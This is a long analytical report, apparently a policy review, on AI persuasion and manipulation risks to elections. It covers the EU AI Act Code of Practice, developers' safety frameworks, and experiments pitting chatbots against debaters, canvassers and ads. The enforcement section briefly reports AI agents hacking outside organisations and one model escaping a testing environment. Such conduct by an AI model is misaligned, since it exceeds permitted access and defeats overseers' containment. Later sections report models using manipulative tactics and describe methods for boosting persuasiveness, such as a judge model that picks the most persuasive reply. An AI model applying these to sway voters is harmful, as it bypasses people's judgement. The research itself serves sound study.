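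- forged election records
- bias that pushes some groups out of public debate
- governments using AI without explaining how

The paper proposes a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It would also add hacking of voter databases to the cyberattack category and restrict features such as deepfakes in election settings. It criticises the drafting process, in which, by its count, civil society organisations made up only 11% of participants while nearly half came from industry.

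The Code's appendix on types of risk names both democratic processes and concentration of power, so the Partnership is mistaken in saying that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also notes that the appendix's examples extend to harms to democratic processes. The Partnership's objection still holds in a narrower form, because those examples are prompts for the company's own list, and the company decides whether they amount to systemic risks.

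A separate category would force every signatory to write election scenarios, which seems worthwhile, but it wouldn't make all the listed threats testable. Evaluators can test how convincingly a model forges a results sheet, but not whether a ministry will later be open about using the model.

The vagueness has a practical defence, since a detailed list would date quickly and companies are supposed to supply the detail in their scenarios. The drafters also ask companies to read the Code in light of its purpose. But this works only if somebody checks the scenarios, and the AI Office has been paying for help with that. In the tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked contractors to run workshops to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and to build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts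 the total at €9.08 million for six lots. One covers harmful manipulation and another "sociotechnical" risks, which may be a better fit for harms that arise from widespread use.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is developing the sociotechnical risk models and evaluations with partners. The nonprofit FAR.AI is a subcontractor for red teaming on the manipulation lot, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Keeping the tests private stops developers from training a model to pass them, but outside researchers won't be able to check whether the tests measure manipulation or something that merely resembles it.

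### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

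The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Chatbots must now tell users they are talking to an AI, and people who publish deepfakes must label them. These two rules also apply to weaker models, so they cover some of what the definition of systemic risk leaves out. However, a consultant who fakes a president's voice to keep voters at home is unlikely to label it, and neither rule requires anyone to measure persuasion.

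The Office's capacity to run its own tests is modest. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Office was also still working out who counts as a qualified outside evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on independence and qualifications, planned for July, weeks before enforcement began.

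Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their special duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

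In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Office's inquiries to AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that reporting, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents but the Office found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. One of the models had escaped from a testing environment, and it is unclear how far the law covers damage a model does before release.

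Virkkunen did not mention manipulation or elections when describing the requests. That is understandable in a year of hacking incidents, and her questions about evaluators' access and monitoring would also matter for manipulation. But the AI Office hasn't publicly challenged any company's manipulation tier, so outsiders don't know how demanding a tier has to be.

A common clause in developers' own rules lets them relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a July meeting with signatories, the Office said it wants companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This restriction matters for persuasion because a rival with a similar chatbot nearly always exists.

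### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Large developers had their own rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, before the Code existed. These list the dangerous capabilities a company tracks and the steps it will take when a model reaches them. The frameworks differ more on persuasion than on almost anything else.

OpenAI was the first large company to set a release threshold for persuasion. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or lower after it had added safeguards.

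The threshold led OpenAI to publish results on political persuasion in its GPT-4o system card of August 2024, a report on the tests it ran before release. OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with professional writers' articles. The AI material was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put the model just inside the medium band. OpenAI also tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race, and measured how far their party preference shifted. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by a person, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk to 0.8%.

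These tests came closer to voting than most, and choosing uncompetitive states was a careful way to avoid influencing a real race. But they compared the model with skilled people, which is little help in predicting what happens when one campaign can hold a million conversations at once. A voice model that is 65% as persuasive as a human canvasser could have far more influence in total if it costs a hundredth as much.

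Some later tests were less directly about politics. The December 2024 card for OpenAI's o1 model reports two games, one in which the model tries to get another AI to say a secret word and one in which it tries to talk another AI into giving it money. Such games are easy to repeat with every new model. But tricking a chatbot into a donation might have little to do with changing a voter's mind, so it is doubtful that these games measure a model's risk to elections.

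In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with the rest through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

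The reasoning is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that misuse depends on context that the model lacks, and a ban backed by investigations may well prevent more harm than a threshold would. But under a definition built around mass casualties and economic loss, hardly any harm to democracy would qualify, however well someone could measure it. An election can be swung without any deaths, and the decline of trust in public institutions is slow and hard to value in money. The public also lost a regular measurement. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 assesses the framework's three remaining categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

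Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a likely result. The company's report on Gemini 3 Pro that November placed the model below the level. The level concerns effects over the course of conversations, which suits chatbots, but "severe" and "substantially" leave much to judgement. For example, a model that swayed 2% of voters in a close election might not count as substantially changing anyone's beliefs.

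The other three companies set no such threshold in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, while the company's usage policy forbids election abuse. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. It also limited how often a model may lie on an honesty test, which is related to manipulation but measures how prone the model is to lying rather than its ability to change people's minds.

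| Company | Framework | Threshold for persuasion or manipulation | Signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Removed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Added | Yes (as Google) |
| Anthropic | 2025 versions | None | Yes |
| Meta | February 2025 | None | No |
| xAI | August 2025 | None | Yes |

The table records the companies' documents as of 2025, and newer versions may differ because companies revise them often. For the four signatories, the Code now matters more than the third column because it makes manipulation a compulsory risk. Each signatory has to define a measurable tier for that risk and explain to the AI Office why its models are acceptable, even if the framework it uses worldwide never mentions manipulation. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code, as Daws (2026)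 reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

Meta refused to sign, and the European Partnership for Democracy takes this as evidence that voluntary rules are too weak for elections. Meta still has to comply with the Act if its models carry systemic risk. But the Act itself doesn't list four compulsory risks, so Meta has more room to argue that manipulation isn't specific to its most advanced models. That argument matters more because Meta releases open-weight models.

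None of the five frameworks sets a threshold for concentration of power or for the accuracy of answers about voting. The Code at least lists concentration of power among its examples, but a developer could satisfy its own 2025 framework without checking whether its model would help an official get around a court.

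## Experiments comparing models with human persuaders and advertisements

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to define measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. The most direct way to measure this kind of risk is to have a model argue with people and see whether they change their minds. Researchers have done this with tens of thousands of participants. Many also test a human persuader or an advertisement, because a chatbot adds little risk if existing methods change minds just as well.

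### Measuring a change of mind

Nearly all of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the voting age should be 16", from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group that does something unrelated, often chatting with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups.

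Suppose each group has 1,000 people and starts at an average of 40. Afterwards, the people who had the conversation average 52, and the control group averages 42. The persuasive effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument. Random assignment makes it very likely that the groups were alike at the start, so the conversation is the only plausible cause of the 10-point difference.

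An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest stayed where they were. Some researchers also use "percentage points" to mean movement along a 0–100 scale, while others use it for the share of people who end up supporting a policy. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 has moved ten points on the scale but counts as one new supporter. Figures from different studies therefore often can't be compared directly.

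### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with unusually strong human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a human or one of several leading models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or a model.

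Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Others had qualified through a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten topics and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI. The other 19 were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes in their careers.

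| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament qualifiers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' effect was about 13 points. Debaters did almost twice as well as ordinary people, so skill clearly helped the humans, but no individual human in the first two experiments beat the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

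The format probably made some of the human persuaders less effective. Canvassers who had held thousands of conversations did slightly worse than amateurs selected through an online tournament, perhaps because canvassers are used to talking and here they had to type. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared text that way. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than a world champion debater, but the experiments only tested persuasion between strangers.

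People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers knew well and for which their firm had raised more than £820,000 between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain concretely what donations achieve. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. These sums are small, but the participants were giving up their own money.

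### What happens at human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help people catch up with the AI by giving 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages with more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

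Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made a much bigger difference. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write each message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and keep its messages to about the same length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

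The researchers think the amount of information explains this. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across all human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants suspected the partner of making things up.

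The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters persuaded people just as well as the slowed-down AI, but the published figures imply that they made four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the AI.

The human-speed test bears on whether the danger lies in the model or in how it is deployed. A chat window allows long, instant replies, but a phone call doesn't, because nobody can speak 294 words in a second. The same model might therefore beat champion debaters in one deployment and only match them in another. Even matching them would be significant, because a campaign can hire very few champion debaters but can run many slow conversations with a model at once.

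### Chatbots against campaign videos

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of g = 0.02 in favour of AI, which was indistinguishable from zero. Here g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a g of 0.02 is half a point.

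That average covers quite different results, and the meta-analysis estimates that about three quarters of the variation comes from real differences between the studies, not chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several studies used the much older GPT-3. In most of the comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of what older models could do, often without being able to respond to the other person, but it provides little evidence about a model that a company is about to release.

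Nearly half of its participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla, Quan Le and three colleagues. That study found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, but three of the researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer models and got a different result.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 participants. In August 2025 they showed some people a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots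 raised it by 20.3. Even the least persuasive model, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

This direct comparison covers immigration only. The researchers had also made a video against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced it with a blank page. They instead used the video's effect from their 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, larger than either figure.

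Some of the chatbots' advantage over a short video may come simply from having people's attention for longer, since participants exchanged seven messages with a chatbot that typically wrote more than 600 words. In a real campaign, that attention costs money. The 2025 framework estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. It still expressed doubt that the chatbots of the time posed a substantial threat, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to one.

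Newer models came out soon after the August experiment began, so the team ran a second one in November with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and, again, Grok 4. Claude came first and Grok last in both rounds. But this ranking averages over two sets of instructions. Half of the conversations used a plain prompt that just told the model to persuade. The other half used a prompt that told it to rely on information, which had worked best in an earlier British study. The effects in November, in percentage points, were as follows:

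| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. In August, the information prompt had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The margins of error in the November figures are wide, so the exact order is uncertain, but a regulator who used only the information prompt could have underestimated GPT-5's persuasiveness by almost half. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 did well with the plain prompt because it often urged people to take a concrete step, such as calling their state representative. This is only a correlation, and the model may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind.

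The experiments also provide some evidence about propensity. In thousands of conversations, the researchers recorded one refusal, in which Claude declined to argue for one side and set out both. Complying is arguably the right behavior on policy questions like these, since arguing for a higher minimum wage is ordinary politics. But the lack of refusals means that developers weren't relying on them to limit this kind of persuasion.

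### Real candidates in three countries

People may be harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about tuition fees. Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in a study published by *Nature* in December 2025, which Waldron (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The team ran similar experiments before 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. There the bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

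Some people also changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author, says about one in ten did so in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), though he adds that intentions are not the same as votes. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, which would be a little over one point for the Trump voters. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist at Purdue University who wrote a commentary on the research, sounds more sceptical about votes in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. She says a bot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate but doesn't change their view of their own.

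The American effect may have been small because most voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came when 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. If that pattern holds, referendums and local races are more exposed than presidential elections, and an evaluation that tests a model only on famous candidates would understate the risk.

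Rand and his colleagues say that the pro-Harris bot's effect was roughly four times that of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but they took the advertising figures from earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues object that such comparisons are unreliable because the participants and settings differed, so they included a video in their own experiment.

Lin's team checked the bots' claims with an AI fact-checker that they had validated against professional human fact-checkers. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Rand suspects the models reproduce a pattern in their training data, since studies have found that right-leaning content online is less accurate on average. So a tester who measures the accuracy of a model's political arguments for only one side may get a misleading result.

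The bots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, so it doesn't prove that facts are what persuades people. But *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, supports Lin's interpretation. Of the people who leaned towards believing a theory, 16.5% ended up leaning against it after a normal conversation, but only 5.7% did when the AI couldn't use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Making the AI's replies about half as long had no clear effect, so people weren't persuaded simply by the length of the replies.

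### Persuading people and manipulating them

The Code is concerned with manipulation, but none of the experiments so far separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

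They treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons that they can examine and reject. Manipulation deliberately bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because the attempt disrespects their judgement. The researchers call this *process harm*. *Outcome harm* occurs if the person then believes or does something bad for them.

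The experiments measured technique and effect separately. In the public policy version, a participant in India might first rate a plan to replace farm subsidies with payments into farmers' bank accounts. The control group read six cards that argued for one side. Everyone else discussed the plan with the model for at least five exchanges. For some of them, the model's instructions gave it a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. For others, the instructions gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards participants rated the plan again, and could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a civic group. (The petition and the group were fictitious, which the researchers explained at the end.)

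A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics classed as manipulative, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when the instructions asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. The lower figure suggests that Gemini has some propensity to manipulate in pursuit of a goal, although the list of tactics is debatable. It includes appeals to fear, for example, and a frightening warning that a policy will cause deaths may be true.

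The researchers counted how many people became more convinced of their existing view, switched sides, agreed to sign or agreed to donate. On public policy, the model beat the cards on every measure except donations. The manipulative instructions led to more than three times as many manipulative responses as the others, but no detectable extra persuasion.

The results were less consistent on other topics. Under manipulative instructions, the model strengthened more people's views about an investment and got more people to switch their preference between two food supplements. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may well use guilt because the other person is already resisting.

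A model's use of manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict whether it persuades people. Developers therefore can't replace experiments with an automated count of those tactics, even though the count needs no participants and could be run on every new model. Measuring only the effect has a weakness too, because it doesn't distinguish a person who signs after hearing sound arguments from one who signs out of shame. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

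The results also varied by topic and country. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Its safety training may have made its conversation duller on health, and the control group's cards on that topic were unusually convincing. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model only on American voters would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian voters.

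The researchers kept the possible harms mild because they can't ethically talk people into something that really hurts them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the announcement of the study on DeepMind's website, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. DeepMind still bases its release tests on these methods, including the test that placed Gemini 3 Pro below the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. That is reasonable, since the alternative is to have no evidence from people, but the threshold refers to severe harm and the experiment can only measure mild changes.

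### From a paid conversation to a vote

Unlike voters, the participants in these experiments were paid for their time. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Few people would spend 14 minutes with a campaign's chatbot unpaid, and those who would probably already support the campaign. This is a strong reason not to multiply a 13-point effect by the size of the electorate, and evidence from real campaigns has so far tended to show weak effects.

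A chatbot that changes no one's opinion might still help a campaign by getting its existing supporters to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, although opinions shifted mostly among those who didn't.

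These experiments also cast doubt on opinion change as a measure of risk. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't collect the most signatures. In the second experiment, a prompt to give information about the issue was among the best of eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still worked. The effects on signing were all fairly similar, so a weak relationship between opinion change and signing would be hard to detect. A developer who tests only opinions could therefore misidentify the most dangerous prompt. Signing a petition is also much easier than voting, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on votes.

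A campaign has to find people who will listen, but the company behind a popular AI assistant already has an audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the possibility that the suppliers of persuasive AI will gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. The same model could therefore pose a very different risk when its developer uses it to persuade people than when a small charity does.

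Another limitation is that each participant heard from only one side. In an election, both sides can use chatbots, and if they reach equal numbers of people, their effects will partly cancel out. In Lin's American experiment, the 1.5-point shift towards Trump would offset part of the 3.9-point shift towards Harris. Opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as biased. But warning people may not help much, since in *Just the Facts* the AI was about as effective when participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

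Most of the figures above also come from questions people answered immediately after the conversation. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

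An effect of 1.9 points many months after a single chat is surprisingly durable for political persuasion. For an election, however, the important period is the last few weeks, and the evidence on how long effects last over that span is thin and inconsistent. A third of Lin's American effect survived for a month, whereas the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o voice conversations had almost disappeared after a week. It is also unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, a single session will understate the influence of an assistant that people consult every day.

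Even a large and lasting effect wouldn't show that a model is harmful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that AI persuasion might improve public knowledge, depending on what it replaces, since much political campaigning is also selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy alongside the persuasive effect. This won't catch every problem because, as Rand told Waldron, a bot can also mislead people with accurate claims by leaving things out.

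Finally, a developer would have to repeat the experiment for each new model. A basic version isn't expensive. Suppose that people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between its new model and the last one. The standard formula gives the number of participants needed for each model:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² ≈ 1,570

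Hackenburg and Wagner's team paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute experiment with 3,140 people would cost about £12,500. But one such experiment isn't enough, because DeepMind's results didn't carry over between topics or countries. Testing three topics in ten countries would take about 94,000 people and £375,000. A large company can afford that, but it would struggle to find so many participants within the Code's 20 business days. Arranging expert opponents takes even longer, since the debaters needed three weeks' notice before their first conversation.

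A developer could run the full experiment only when a model is much more capable than the last one, and compare smaller updates on a single topic. This compromise depends on persuasive power rising with general ability. However, changing the prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect, so even a minor update might matter if it changes how a model responds to instructions.

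## Experiments on how prompts, training and product design change a model's influence

A persuasion score measured before release applies to one version of a model under one set of instructions. After release, campaigns and companies write their own instructions, connect the model to search and memory, and train it further if its weights are public. The developer may also update it every few months. The score is informative only if it still holds after these changes, or if testers can estimate how much the changes will raise it.

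### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the largest set of experiments on this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues, and the conversations covered 707 issues in total. The smallest models could run on a laptop, and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information the models had about each participant. They measured persuasive effects on a 0–100 scale of agreement.

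| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
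| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers' estimates imply that a hundred times as much computing power would make a model 3.2 points more persuasive, less than GPT-4o gained from new training at what was thought to be the same size. OpenAI published its persuasion tests for GPT-4o in August 2024, before that gain, so they probably understate how persuasive GPT-4o later became.

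Of the eight versions of the instructions, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners, appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The number of factual claims explained much of the difference between conditions, which fits the later finding that an AI slowed to human speed was no longer more persuasive than elite debaters. But Chen and colleagues found that the same information prompt made OpenAI's models less persuasive, so the best instructions depend on the model and a tester has to try several.

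Changes that made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. OpenAI's new training also made GPT-4o about 13 percentage points less accurate in these conversations.

The false claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models make more mistakes when producing as many facts as possible. Either way, a tester who measures accuracy with ordinary questions will probably overestimate how accurate the same model would be when a campaign uses it.

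The researchers also estimated that a campaign combining the most effective settings could achieve an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims made with these settings were inaccurate, almost twice the average.

### A small model with a good judge

Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B moved opinions by about 6 points after ordinary training for conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this to about 9 points, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model trained with roughly fifty times as much computing power.

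To do this, they collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, and recorded how far each person's opinion moved. They used these conversations to train a judge, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be at a given point in a conversation. For each answer, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and the judge chose one to send. Llama's weights stayed the same.

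If a regulator set a limit of 8 points, the same Llama model would pass when tested on its own and fail with the judge attached. The EU's AI Act wouldn't presume that Llama needs the strictest assessment, because training it took about 7.5 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a thirteenth of the Act's threshold.

The judge was a version of GPT-4o, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Few amateurs could have repeated that in 2025, but if somebody publishes a judge, everyone else can use it. Adding a judge helped the commercial models much less, perhaps because the 12 replies it chose from were too similar for the choice to matter.

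It is also unclear which kind of training makes a model most persuasive. In the British experiments, training models to copy successful conversations made them no more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 835 people in which training a small Llama model on persuasive texts did make it more persuasive. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two texts, added nothing. If one method doesn't make a model more persuasive, its developer can't rule out that someone else will find a method that does.

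Whether an improved small model crosses a threshold depends on how the developer defines it. If the limit is a fixed number of points, small models will probably cross it eventually, so someone has to keep testing them. If the limit is relative to the best existing models, an improved small model may never reach it, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was already well ahead of Llama with its judge. But the existence of a better model doesn't reduce the small model's effect on the voters who talk to it.

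### Knowing the voter

In the British experiments, personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. The researchers tried telling the model what the person thought and why, and also trained models on data that included people's age, gender and party. Many people worry most about personalised persuasion, partly because of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm alleged to have targeted individual voters in 2016.

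Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. They had 900 people debate a topic, such as school uniforms, for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person. Without it, GPT-4 was not detectably more or less persuasive than a person.

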